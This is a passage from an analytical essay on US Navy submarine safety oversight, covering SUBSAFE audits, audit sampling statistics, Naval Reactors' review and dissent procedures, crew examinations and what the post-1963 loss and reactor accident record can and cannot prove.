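Each certification audit covers one submarine. In a functional audit, the safety office reviews an organisation's procedures and practices and watches some of its work in progress to judge whether the organisation can produce certifiable work. NASA's team observed functional audits of Electric Boat and the Navy office that supervises it over five days in September 2002. The safety office also audits government shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and NAVSEA headquarters, drawing on experts from Navy laboratories and shipyards.

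Audits of headquarters are still producing findings. In 2024 and 2025 the safety office audited NAVSEA's own Attack Submarine Program Office. It rated the office satisfactory both times but made 15 recommendations, 12 about management and three about quality assurance. According to DoD OIG, 14 were closed by April 2026. The remaining one concerned the office's failure to retain serialised records properly, which matters because SUBSAFE depends on keeping records for the life of a submarine. The program office said its corrections were 75% complete, and NAVSEA gave it until 31 May to finish.

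Submarines in service have more layers of audit beneath this one. The crew's quality assurance inspectors verify each SUBSAFE job. The squadron assesses the submarine, and the fleet command audits the squadron's quality assurance program about once a year. In June 2023 a squadron assessing USS New Hampshire found its SUBSAFE program below standards and listed six deficiencies. The crew had to correct two of them before the submarine next got underway, and it corrected all six on time.

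The inspector general concluded that this oversight was effective and made no recommendations. The New Hampshire case supports that conclusion, because the squadron recorded an unwelcome result and the crew acted on it. But the inspector general's own check was fairly light. It covered three submarines and four packages of maintenance records, and relied mostly on audit reports and interviews. The six fleet audits it reviewed gave satisfactory ratings in every category. Those ratings may be deserved, but because they are all the same, they provide little information about who is doing better or worse.

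### Critiques and trouble reports

Audits are periodic, so the Navy also wants workers to report problems as they happen. In 2002, Portsmouth was holding about 140 "critiques" of non-nuclear work a year. A critique is a meeting about something that went wrong, usually held within a day or two. The people involved first give independent statements of what happened. The group then keeps asking why until it reaches a cause it can correct. The yard considered finding root causes the hardest part of the process, and had tried several formal methods without finding one that was clearly best.

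A problem also required a trouble report, which went to the other naval shipyards, if someone was hurt, equipment was damaged or other yards could learn something important from it. If the problem could affect another yard, Portsmouth had to send a preliminary notice within 24 hours. The final report was due within 10 days and had to give the cause, the extent of the problem and the steps to prevent it from happening again. For the most serious cases, all the senior managers joined the review, and every level of management had to sign the report.

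The yard's agreement with the union required members to take part in critiques but barred managers from using the results to discipline them. Workers could be punished for failing to report a mistake, but not for making an honest one. A fitter might damage the valve's sealing surface when nobody is looking. He faces an uncomfortable meeting if he reports it, and possible punishment if he hides it and someone finds out. He therefore has good reason to report it, as long as he believes managers will follow both rules and thinks there is a fair chance of being caught.

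The number of critiques is hard to interpret by itself. A fall from 140 to 70 could mean the yard was making half as many mistakes or that people were reporting fewer of them. An outside audit can help distinguish the two because it finds some of the problems nobody reported.

### What a sample can find

Auditors can't read every record, so they check a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is defective and an auditor picks *n* at random from a large file, the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one defective record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are defective and the auditor samples 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

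That is a good result for a modest amount of work, but if only one record in 1,000 were defective, the same sample would find a bad one just 26% of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 records to get back to 95%. A clean sample of 300 is also consistent with a defect rate of up to about 1%, or 100 bad records in a file of 10,000. Three vertical audits of randomly chosen components would have only a 3% chance of finding a defect that affected 1% of components. They are useful because the auditor can choose the components whose failure would matter most and find problems that a quick look would miss.

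SUBSAFE's auditors plan their samples, so the formula is only a benchmark. They can do better than the benchmark by looking where they expect trouble, but they may do worse if the shipyard can guess where they will look.

The formula also assumes that an auditor who checks a bad record can tell that it is bad. Suppose a qualified inspector never tests the valve but signs the form anyway, after filling in the right pressure, the right duration and the number of a real gauge. When the auditor compares the form with the requirement, the form passes.

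If an auditor can recognise only a fraction *r* of the bad records, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. With 1% of records bad and a sample of 300, it falls quickly:

| Share of bad records an auditor would recognise | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the last row, a larger sample doesn't help, because the auditor could read every record in the file and still find nothing wrong. This is a practical problem because people have faked test records for submarine parts.

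A vertical audit improves the odds of catching a false record if the record conflicts with other facts, such as the inspector being on leave that day or the gauge being away for calibration. Asking who witnessed the test is especially useful, because a false answer usually requires a second person to lie or to sign without watching. But if the inspector was at work, the gauge was available and a colleague habitually signed without watching, auditors can ask all nine questions and still miss the false record.

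The more reliable method is to measure the part itself, as Portsmouth's ultrasonic teams did with Thresher's joints. If auditors retested 300 valves with an accurate test, the first row of the table would apply again. Retesting costs far more than reading 300 forms, and some tests can't be repeated on the part. Measuring how well steel resists cracking means breaking a piece of it, so an auditor who doubts the original figure needs spare metal that someone kept from the same batch.

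## How does Naval Reactors hold itself to its own standards?

SUBSAFE separates the people who set the requirements from the people with a deadline, and a third office audits both. At Naval Reactors, one admiral sets the standards for every naval reactor, manages the work, inspects it and answers for its safety. This looks like the arrangement SUBSAFE is supposed to prevent, because the person who would suffer from a delay also decides whether to allow one. As safeguards, Naval Reactors relies on the admiral's long term in office and on making it hard for anyone to settle a technical question without other engineers seeing it.

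### The director's position in law

When Rickover founded the organisation in 1948, the Navy operated the ships and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, controlled reactor research. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, his 2003 testimony to Congress as director, Bowman explained that Rickover needed authority in both and so created a joint program. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, gave Congress his reasons two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. The Navy often split a program among five or six admirals, and he thought that sharing responsibility this way "really means that no one is responsible".

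Rickover retired in 1982 after almost 34 years, and the arrangement might have ended with him. President Reagan preserved it in Executive Order 12344, and Congress put the order's provisions into law in 1984 and 1999 (Public Laws 98-525 and 106-65). When Bowman testified, the main terms were:

- The director is a four-star admiral and also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Department of Energy.
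- The term is eight years. NASA (2003), in a second report on the submarine program, calls this the longest chartered term in the military.
- The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The director is responsible for research, design, purchasing, construction, testing, operation, maintenance, refuelling and disposal, as well as for training crews and controlling radiation.

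An admiral who approves a shortcut in his first year may well still be director when the part fails. The staff stay even longer. Bowman's section heads, the senior managers under him, averaged more than 25 years in the program, and a junior engineer who designs a component often becomes responsible for it once it is in service. People therefore have a self-interested reason to be careful, in addition to any others.

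The director's long term probably also helps him resist other admirals who want their ships sooner, since many of them will change jobs before he does. Rickover told Congress that it had supported him fully for thirty years but the Navy and the Defense Department had been less consistent. However, a long term also protects a bad director.

### Rickover's principles

Rickover thought every part of his program depended on the others, so nobody could adopt only the convenient ones. It annoyed him when people asked for the secret of his success. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering problems once wanted a copy of just one procedure, for identifying faulty equipment, but it didn't help. According to Rickover, the admiral hoped a checklist would spare him from understanding the problem.

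Rickover firmly believed that one person should be in charge and that the people making technical decisions should understand the technology. He scorned the idea that someone with a management degree could run anything, and preferred to make good engineers into managers.

He also thought people were too ready to hope things would work out, especially on a project they had spent years on. Several times he had stopped work to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay, and he said the person in charge had to set this example personally. He went on the first sea trials of every nuclear ship.

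Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible conditions, rather than the average or probable conditions that a statistical approach would have used. They chose materials with a known record and tested a full plant on land before the same design went to sea. No inspection catches every flaw, but conservative design gives parts strength to spare, so they can survive some of the flaws that inspectors miss.

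People often pressed Rickover to reduce radiation shielding to make ships smaller and lighter, but he refused. He calculated that removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would make the boat only 2% lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

### How one decision gets made

Naval Reactors had about 380 people at headquarters in 2003, roughly 300 of them engineers. Headquarters directed two government-owned, contractor-run laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which had about 5,500 staff and worked only for Naval Reactors. The laboratories did most of the design work, and headquarters decided whether to accept it.

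Suppose engineers at Bettis conclude that crews could inspect a certain coolant pump less often. The change would save money and time in dock, and reasonable-sounding proposals like this can weaken a checking system over the years. The case is invented, but the procedure is the one NASA describes.

Bettis staff must form their own view without asking headquarters in advance whether it would agree, so that the laboratory remains responsible for its assessment. Experts in all the related fields review the recommendation. If any of them disagree, the letter must include their objection and the laboratory's reason for not following it. An objection about reactor safety must also go to the laboratory's general manager. The author then sends the letter to everyone with an interest, including people at the other laboratory.

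At headquarters, the letter goes to the engineer responsible for the pump, who is on the lowest of four levels of authority. She asks other engineers for comments, consults more experienced people in her group and decides whether to approve the change. She then writes the reply, which has to be her best attempt at a final letter.

She circulates this reply within headquarters and makes two lists, one of people who must concur in writing and one of people who only receive a copy. Anyone who gets a copy can ask to join the first list or say that someone else belongs on it. Project officers, who look after particular ships, are responsible for spotting missing names. Without these checks, an author in a hurry could leave out the colleague most likely to object.

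The director gets a pink copy at the same time. Rickover began this practice in July 1949, and Bowman was still receiving a copy of every recommended action 54 years later. If the director questions a letter, it goes on "hold", and nobody can send it until the author and her section head have cleared it with him. He can also bring in reviewers from other fields.

Each engineer who concurs has to be satisfied that the action is sound in his own field and suitable overall. A materials specialist who is satisfied that the metal in a pump will last therefore shouldn't sign if he suspects that the crew will miss a leak. An engineer who disagrees first tries to settle the matter with the proposal's author, and then their section heads try. If that fails, whoever still disagrees writes a dissent. The director discusses the proposal and the dissent with those involved, then either asks for more analysis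 or decides.

If the letter changes substantially after people have concurred, its author must go back to them or circulate it again with a new pink copy. For a change that affects how sailors operate the plant, officers with recent experience at sea must concur, and a ship may try the new procedure under controlled conditions first. The laboratories and shipyards that receive the letter are supposed to object if they see a technical problem, even after headquarters has decided.

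All of this happens in writing. In 2003, staff could not authorise anything by email, and they had to document any official information they exchanged by telephone. The quicker process for urgent equipment problems still required a written record and the same reviews. Headquarters also encouraged engineers to write "Why?" documents explaining technical decisions. These help preserve old checks, because a test looks like a waste of money once nobody remembers what it was for.

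At Naval Reactors, a decision like Portsmouth's to stop testing Thresher's joints should reach the director on pink paper before it takes effect, but only if someone puts the decision in a letter.

However, more signatures may not make a decision safer, because each signer may check less carefully when others are also checking. If five engineers review a letter independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. But if each relies on the other four and has only a 20% chance of noticing it, the combined chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A single engineer with a 70% chance would do slightly better than all five. Naval Reactors tries to avoid this by telling each signer that they are fully responsible. This is sensible, but it's hard to know how many still believe it when they have many letters to sign.

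### A safety section without a veto

Unlike SUBSAFE's safety office, the reactor safety section at Naval Reactors can't block a decision. In 2003 it was one of 25 sections at headquarters. Its head had no reactor system to manage, and so had less reason than others to trade a technical requirement for a lower cost. The section either concurred in decisions that affected safety or received a copy of them. If it disagreed with another section, the dispute went to the director, like any other. The laboratories' safety committees worked in much the same way, commenting on proposals without approving or rejecting them.

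Bowman called this "mainstreaming" safety. He told Congress that, as Chief of Naval Personnel, he had startled an audience at the military's equal opportunity institute by saying he planned to put them out of their jobs. He meant that a good organisation wouldn't need specialists to remind managers to do the right thing. Similarly, if a safety office always has the last word, the engineer responsible for the pump may start leaving safety to that office. At Naval Reactors, she remains just as responsible when the safety section agrees with her.

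Bowman still wanted a safety section. It kept the models used in safety analysis up to date, remembered past problems and followed what civilian regulators were learning. It also gave him an independent check that his staff weren't "normalizing" threats to safety. The idea of normalization is associated with the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book on the 1986 Challenger disaster describes how engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals because earlier flights had survived it. Naval Reactors based part of a three-hour seminar on the book, and by May 2003 the Knolls laboratory had given the seminar 143 times, to more than 5,000 people.

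The safety section has no veto. In routine cases this may not matter much, because any engineer asked to concur can force a dispute up to the director. It matters more when the director is wrong, because he can overrule a dissent, unlike the official who certifies a submarine under SUBSAFE.

The system therefore depends heavily on the director wanting to hear that he is wrong. Bowman told Congress that dissenters had no reason to fear reprisals and that he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus. According to NASA's report, he was uncomfortable when he heard no disagreement about an important decision. But this evidence comes largely from the director himself, and he or his predecessors had personally chosen the dissenters. NASA's team relied mostly on a few meetings with Naval Reactors, whose representative also verified the report's description of the program. The report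 explains how dissent is supposed to work, but not how often directors overruled it or what happened afterwards.

Naval Reactors also manages its own programs, so an outside manager with a deadline can't relax a reactor requirement. NASA says this keeps budget and schedule pressure away from reactor safety, but that is only partly convincing, because Naval Reactors has deadlines too, and its director has to weigh them against everything else. Bowman said his staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and only then considered cost and schedule. "If we need more time or more money, we ask for it," he told Congress. This is the right order, but no separate office can enforce it.

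### How bad news reaches the director

The director can only deal with problems he hears about, so many people have to write to him. In 2003 the heads of the field offices, their technical assistants and the general managers of the main contractors wrote every two weeks. Many managers one level down wrote every four weeks. The field office heads and contractors also spoke to the director privately at least every two weeks. Rickover had demanded weekly letters from the people overseeing his training reactors.

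The captain of each nuclear-powered ship wrote a letter every three months, or every month while the ship was in for maintenance. There were roughly 80 such ships in 2003, so captains alone sent at least 320 letters a year.

Many of these letters overlap. During an overhaul, for example, the ship's captain and the head of the local field office both write to the director about the same shipyard. Both know that if one leaves out an embarrassing fault, the other may mention it. The director's time limits how well this works, since he also gets a pink copy of every outgoing letter. A tired reader could easily miss a warning in the fourth paragraph of a routine report.

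Separate reports cover anything that goes wrong with a reactor plant, including mistakes in training and paperwork. Staff picture problems as a pyramid, with many small deficiencies at the bottom, near misses above them and incidents near the top. The captain must write a report on any incident and send it directly to the director. A near miss usually gets a formal management review. The crew handles most smaller problems itself but still has to hold a critique. Outside examiners later read these critiques to judge how honestly the crew assesses itself.

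In a course for future captains, one instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity and the next about picocuries, a unit 10¹⁸ times smaller. The lesson is that a crew that worries about picocuries won't have to deal with megacuries. The same thinking applies to alarms. Naval plants have alarms only for conditions that need a response, and crews don't routinely run the reactor with such a condition uncorrected. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident began, and another 100 went off after it did.

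This approach assumes that large accidents grow out of small problems. That is plausible for leaks, wear and careless habits, which tend to give some warning. A serious design error might give no warning before it causes an accident, so the approach can't replace careful design reviews.

### Inspectors on site

Naval Reactors also stations its own people where the work is done. In 2003 there were about 70 at each of the two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each of the six shipyards that did nuclear work. At the shipyards they usually inspected without warning, on any of the three daily shifts, and could stop an unsafe operation. For other problems they wrote a deficiency report, and the responsible manager had to say how he would fix it. Managers at the laboratories had one week to answer.

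Senior people from headquarters ran these offices and often went back to take its highest posts. Their careers depended on Naval Reactors, not the shipyard, so they probably worried less about being unpopular with the yard's managers.

Every two years about 20 senior people from headquarters also evaluated each shipyard, and the director presented the findings himself. The audit teams were expected to include the engineer responsible for the requirement under review. The person who wrote a rule can see whether it makes sense on the shop floor, in addition to checking whether the yard has followed it, as any auditor with a checklist could.

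Before headquarters visited, the yard had to prepare an honest assessment of its own weaknesses. If headquarters found a problem that the yard had missed, it criticised the yard and looked into whether the managers could judge their own work. Managers were therefore usually better off admitting a fault than letting headquarters find it.

### Examining the crews

A yard can install a reactor perfectly and the crew can still mishandle it. Once a year, therefore, a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board spends two or three days aboard each ship conducting an Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. The board has four to seven members, one or two of whom are senior officers who have already commanded a ship. They do the following:

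1. Give a written exam to the whole engineering department.
2. Go through all of the department's records.
3. Question selected members of the crew in person.
4. Watch the crew respond to simulated emergencies in the engine room.
5. Present the results to the captain, concentrating on the weaknesses.

The board reports to the command responsible for the ship and to Naval Reactors at the same time, so the captain can't keep a bad result to himself. Rickover testified that the Chief of Naval Operations had set up the boards. But the director of Naval Reactors sets the standards they apply, so they are less independent of the program than of the ship. The written exam is useful only if the crew takes it honestly, and some crews have cheated.

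Sailors go through a long selection process before they face one of these boards. Senior engineers interview every officer candidate, and then the director interviews the candidate and makes the final decision. Senior naval officers repeatedly asked Rickover to give up these interviews and accept anyone with good enough grades who could pass the course. He replied that some people who could pass were still unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. He may have been right, but the interviews also let one man's impressions shape the program's whole officer corps.

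In Rickover's time, operators spent six months at nuclear power school, with about 700 hours in class, and another six months running a real reactor on land. He refused to use simulators for this because he thought they taught people that their actions had no consequences. When a student makes a mistake on a simulator, the instructor can put the switch back.

During the second six months a student collected about 1,000 signatures from instructors, each showing that he had learned or done a specific thing. Staff embossed certain signatures to prevent forgery. An officer also had to run the plant for one watch while three examiners, drawn from the Naval Reactors field office, the plant's management and the plant's own watch officers, graded him separately. All three had to pass him. He then took an oral exam, in which any one examiner could fail him. About 12% of officers and 20% of enlisted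 sailors failed academically during the year.

Naval Reactors in effect applies SUBSAFE's rules of evidence to people, and in both programs the evidence expires. By 2003, operators had to requalify every two years, and most ships gave them written exams at least once a month.

### Contracts that don't reward speed

Naval Reactors pays its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee. The contracts NASA described in 2003 had no bonuses or incentive awards. If a laboratory stops for a month to repeat a doubtful test, the government covers the cost and the laboratory earns the same fee. A bonus for finishing on time would give its managers a reason to accept the first result. But a fixed fee also gives the contractor little financial reason to work quickly or cheaply, so headquarters needs enough expertise to tell careful work from needlessly slow work.

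The companies that make key components usually have fixed-price contracts, which create the opposite incentive, because a supplier that skips a step keeps the money it saves. Naval Reactors deals with this partly by staying with a small group of 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which depend on the nuclear Navy for much of their business. It also puts inspectors from a Defense Department contracting agency in their plants. Naval Reactors picks these inspectors individually, and they take technical direction from its field offices rather than their own headquarters.

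A supplier that cheats risks losing Naval Reactors, its main customer, which should be a powerful deterrent. The deterrent is weaker when very few companies can make a part, because Naval Reactors can't easily stop buying from one of them, and the supplier presumably knows it.

### Does anyone outside check?

In most of the arrangements described so far, Naval Reactors checks its contractors, the fleet or itself. Most of its technical requirements are classified, and so are the reports that analyse the safety of its reactors, so an outsider can't tell whether a requirement is strict enough or whether someone has relaxed it. The program says it has never had a reactor accident, but it controls most of the information needed to judge how close it has come to one.

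If Callaghan is right that Rickover persuaded the Thresher court of inquiry to drop its recommendations on reactor operation, Naval Reactors has at least once used its authority to limit outside criticism.

The program can point to some outside review despite its secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power plants, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards both review the classified safety analysis of each new naval plant design. Naval Reactors had developed 27 designs by 2003, or about one every two years, so these reviews weren't rare. The reviewers don't work for the director, but they mainly assess whether a design is safe and can't tell from that whether shipyard workers followed it.

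Better evidence about everyday work comes from the early 1990s, when the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, spent 14 months examining the laboratories and land-based reactors. NASA says the investigators had unrestricted access to people, facilities and records. They looked at 919 formal audits that field offices had done at the laboratories over three years, and another 28 by Naval Reactors. They also saw 199 radiological deficiency reports that one laboratory had written in a single month.

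The investigators found that nearly all of these problems were minor, and took their number as a sign of thorough auditing. They also read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports from the nine land-based reactors, and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes by trainees. They told Congress that they had found "no significant deficiencies".

This is good evidence that the program wasn't using secrecy to hide serious problems, at least on land. The investigators had no stake in the result and could read documents the public couldn't. But they examined laboratories and training sites, not submarines on patrol, and their work is more than thirty years old. They also depended heavily on reports that people in the program had chosen to write, and they could learn little about an unreported event by reading 1,700 honest reports of blown fuses.

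The criticism is therefore weakest for the design of new reactors, which outside experts regularly review. It is stronger for daily operation and maintenance, where most of the people who can discover violations of Naval Reactors' rules either belong to the program or apply its standards.

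## What does the safety record prove?

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the Navy's checks, but the Navy couldn't easily hide the loss of a submarine and its crew. By the count Sullivan gave Congress, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The only submarine it has lost since 1963, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 without certification.

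The record Sullivan described in 2003 still held in May 2026. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, list only Thresher and Scorpion as nuclear submarines lost at sea, and the Navy retired its last diesel attack submarine in 1990.

"Lost" here means lost at sea, which excludes USS Guitarro and USS Miami. Guitarro sank beside a pier in 1969 while under construction, and the Navy raised it. The Navy scrapped Miami because of damage from a fire in dry dock in 2012.

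### Could the improvement be luck?

Sixteen losses in 48 years is one every three years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years from 1963 to 2026. If losses happen independently at a steady rate and the expected number is *m*, the chance of one or none is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), which is about 1 in 60 million when *m* is 21.

But this assumes that the Navy's submarines faced the same amount of danger in both periods. The Navy had more than 200 submarines by the end of the Second World War, when it was also training crews in a hurry, and 69 at the end of 2025. The fleet was much larger than 69 for most of the Cold War, though, and nuclear submarines spend far more time underwater than diesel ones did. Days at sea would be a better measure than the number of submarines, but comparable figures for the whole period are hard to find. The table therefore includes a deliberately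 harsh correction that halves the exposure after 1963.

At least six American submarines sank after collisions between 1915 and 1963: F-1, O-5, S-51, S-4, S-26 and Stickleback. The last row leaves them out because SUBSAFE doesn't prevent collisions, though it might help a crew survive one.

| Assumption | Losses expected, 1963–2026 | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate, same exposure | 21 | 1 in 60 million |
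| Old rate, half the exposure | 10.5 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Half the exposure, six collisions left out | 6.6 | 1 in 90 |

Even the last row makes luck an unlikely explanation, especially since it still counts Scorpion against the modern fleet.

The comparison is weaker if it starts after the Second World War, when submarines and crews were more like those of the 1960s. The Navy lost three submarines between 1946 and April 1963: Cochino (battery explosion and fire), Stickleback (collision) and Thresher. That is about one every six years, so the loss rate had already fallen by about half before SUBSAFE existed. The difference between three losses in the first 17 years and one in the next 63 is still noticeable. If the rate had been constant, the chance of at least three of the four losses falling in the first 17 years would be about 3%.

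Of those three, only Thresher was lost to anything like the hazard SUBSAFE covers. If one such loss was equally likely at any time in the 80 years, there was a 21% chance it would fall in the first 17. The Navy also started SUBSAFE because of Thresher, so any "before" period that ends in 1963 is bound to include a disaster. Counting older flooding accidents, such as the sinking of USS Squalus in 1939, makes the contrast stronger, but those boats were very different.

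### What else changed

If SUBSAFE were the main reason the Navy loses fewer submarines, losses from flooding should have fallen much more than losses from hazards it doesn't cover, such as collisions. Losing six submarines to collisions in 48 years would imply about eight more losses between 1963 and 2026, but the Navy has had no confirmed loss from a collision in that time. So the Navy made at least one other kind of accident much less deadly, and SUBSAFE's rules aren't the obvious cause.

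Nuclear power is probably part of the explanation. Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), describes the older submarine as really a small surface ship that could submerge only for short periods. It had to surface, or nearly surface, to run its engines and recharge its batteries, which put it in the way of other ships. Better sonar, better navigation and stronger hulls also helped.

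Other navies also improved. The Royal Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, and France has not lost one since Eurydice in 1970. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it had a smaller fleet and has shared naval nuclear technology with the United States since the late 1950s. But its run without a loss began twelve years before SUBSAFE.

The Soviet and Russian navies did much worse than the US Navy, losing the nuclear submarines K-8, K-219, Komsomolets and Kursk between 1970 and 2000, so nuclear power alone didn't make submarines safe. However, all four losses began with fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover. The American advantage probably comes from a wider set of good practices in design, training and maintenance that includes SUBSAFE.

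### Reactor-years and the rule of three

Naval Reactors measures its experience in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor in service for one year. By December 2024 it had more than 7,600 reactor-years, with 97 reactors operating, and its ships had travelled over 177 million miles. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* gives a later figure of more than 179 million miles. The program says it has never had a reactor accident.

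A record with no accidents limits how high the accident rate is likely to be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is e⁻ʳᵀ, which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So after *T* reactor-years with no accident, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

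In 2003 the program had 5,400 reactor-years, so its record was compatible with an accident rate of up to 1 in 1,800 reactor-years. With 7,600 reactor-years, the upper limit is about 1 in 2,500. For a fleet of 97 reactors, that is a 3.8% chance of an accident each year, or one accident every 26 years on average. The true rate could be far lower, but the record can't show that it is. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 the same way would take 30,000 reactor-years, which the present fleet would reach in about 230 years.

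The calculation also treats all these reactors as interchangeable. The Columbia class of missile submarines will have a new reactor core and propulsion plant, so decades of good service from older designs are only indirect evidence about their safety.

A reactor-year at sea also involves less running than one at a power station. Dividing the miles by the reactor-years gives about 23,000 miles per reactor-year, which a ship moving at 15 miles an hour would cover in 65 days. The figure is rough, because carriers have more than one reactor and training reactors on land don't travel, but it suggests that naval reactors are shut down or at low power much of the time.

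Naval Reactors claims a better record than any other nuclear program. American commercial power stations have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one major core meltdown, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, a program with as many reactor-years as Naval Reactors would have had about 1.5 meltdowns by now on average, and a 22% chance of none. There are good engineering reasons to think naval reactors are safer than commercial ones, but the accident count doesn't prove it.

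### What counts as a reactor accident

Two of the Navy's reactors lie on the floor of the Atlantic, but Naval Reactors counts neither loss as a reactor accident. Its reasoning seems to depend on the fuel. Mueller and colleagues explain that radioactive material could escape only if the fuel melted and the sealed system around it also broke. Teams took samples near both wrecks, most recently in 1998, and found no sign of a release from the fuel. They did find cobalt-60 from the cooling systems in the sediment, at less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity.

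This definition is reasonable for someone worried about contamination, but a submariner might also count a reactor failure that sinks the ship. If Rule is right that Thresher's reactor shut down before any flooding, the loss would arguably qualify. Counting one accident in 7,600 reactor-years would raise the 95% upper limit on the accident rate from 1 in 2,500 reactor-years to about 1 in 1,600.

The Department of Energy has a more precise criterion for radiation accidents. It requires an investigation board if someone receives an external dose of 10 rem or more, which is twice the annual limit for a worker. Naval Reactors says it has never had such a case in the fleet, the shipyards or its laboratories. A fixed threshold is useful because nobody can quietly adjust it to improve the results, but it can miss serious injuries. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department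 of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes a worker who got a radioactive particle stuck in his ear canal in 1955. It stayed there for about nine days, and he lost 65% of the hearing in that ear. The program evidently doesn't count this under the 10-rem rule, presumably because the dose was limited to a small part of his body.

The program has widened its definition of "radiological incident" over time to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This is a good way to keep people alert, and the opposite of what a program trying to hide problems would do. But it means nobody can compare incident counts from 1980 and 2025.

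Naval Reactors also compiles most of its own safety record. Its staff wrote all four of the 2026 reports discussed here, and its director approved them. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbours in the past and got results consistent with the Navy's. In 1983 federal occupational health researchers concluded that unreported accidents at Portsmouth were very unlikely. These findings and the 1991 congressional investigation of the laboratories are decent evidence against a large cover-up, but most of it is old.

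### What the 2026 reports add

Radiation doses are more informative than accident counts in one respect, because every monitored worker produces a measurement. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, report that total exposure in 2025 was about 2% of its 1966 peak, although the Navy had 17% more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. Shipyard exposure rose from 176 rem in 2024 to 236 rem in 2025, but the average per person was only 0.009 rem. The program had expected the rise because more ships were in overhaul.

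The dose record is strong evidence that Naval Reactors controls everyday radiation well. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a meltdown, because doses come mainly from routine work.

The same report shows why it matters who keeps the figures. Its table lists 1,902 injury claims and 73 awards over the program's history. But since 2023 the program has left out new claims filed with the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it considers the awards scientifically unjustified. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and the department granted 128, more than the 73 awards in the table.

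Naval Reactors may be right about the science. Of these claimants, 89% had lifetime doses below 1 rem, and the department considers other factors when it makes awards. The report also discloses the omission in a footnote. Even so, it would have been better to keep the claims in the table and explain the objection beside them.

Ordinary workplace safety looks good too, but less exceptional than the program suggests. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives an injury rate of 0.73 per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 in general industry the year before. The program's figures cover laboratories and training sites, not ships or shipyards, so general industry isn't a very demanding comparison. The rate across the Department of Energy was almost the same, at 0.72. Injuries that kept people away from work were more common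 at Naval Reactors, at 0.29 against the department's 0.16.

Mueller and colleagues also describe an overall downward trend in serious near misses over nearly twenty years. But the number stayed between 36 and 39 a year from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 51 in 2025. Some of that increase could be due to chance or better reporting. The program attributes part of it to subcontractors using fall protection improperly and workers failing to recognise hazards.

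### Did the checking make the submarines safe?

The evidence is very uneven for three claims that a clean record can seem to prove: that the submarines are safe, that the checking made them safe, and that people kept the checking up.

The evidence that submarines became safer is strong. With one loss in 63 years, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is one every 13 years, less than a quarter of the old rate. The reactors' accident record is good, but it can't establish the very low risk that the program's engineers aim for, so confidence in the reactors has to come mainly from their design and testing.

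Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that SUBSAFE deserves much of the credit. She devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to it as an example of a successful safety program. She thinks accidents happen not only when parts break but also when organisations fail to enforce limits on how people design and operate a system. SUBSAFE's rules and audits enforce such limits, so on her view the loss record is unsurprising.

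This is more persuasive than the loss record alone because it explains how the checking could prevent a loss. Direct evidence supports parts of the explanation. Inspectors found bad joints on Thresher and unexpected problems on Queenfish. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and wrecked the bow, but the pressure hull held, and the crew blew the ballast tanks and reached the surface. SUBSAFE covers both the hull and the blow system.

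However, nobody knows whether San Francisco would have survived with less checking. The Navy also improved the design of its submarines after Thresher, for example by fitting more powerful systems for blowing the ballast tanks, so even if SUBSAFE prevented a loss, better equipment might have contributed more than better records. People also study SUBSAFE because its record is so good. If many organisations run safety programs, some will have long clean records partly through luck, and researchers can usually find features to admire in those programs.

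Checking probably prevented some losses, since it found defects in parts whose failure could sink a submarine. Nobody knows how many losses it prevented, and the drop from 21 expected losses to one is not a fair estimate of its effect.

The loss record is weakest as evidence that people kept doing the checks. Suppose that, without checking, flooding would sink one submarine every 20 years on average. If the Navy stopped checking for five years, there would still be a 78% chance of no loss. A shipyard could skip tests for years, or a supplier could invent the results, without any submarine being lost.

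## Where has the checking failed or been faked?

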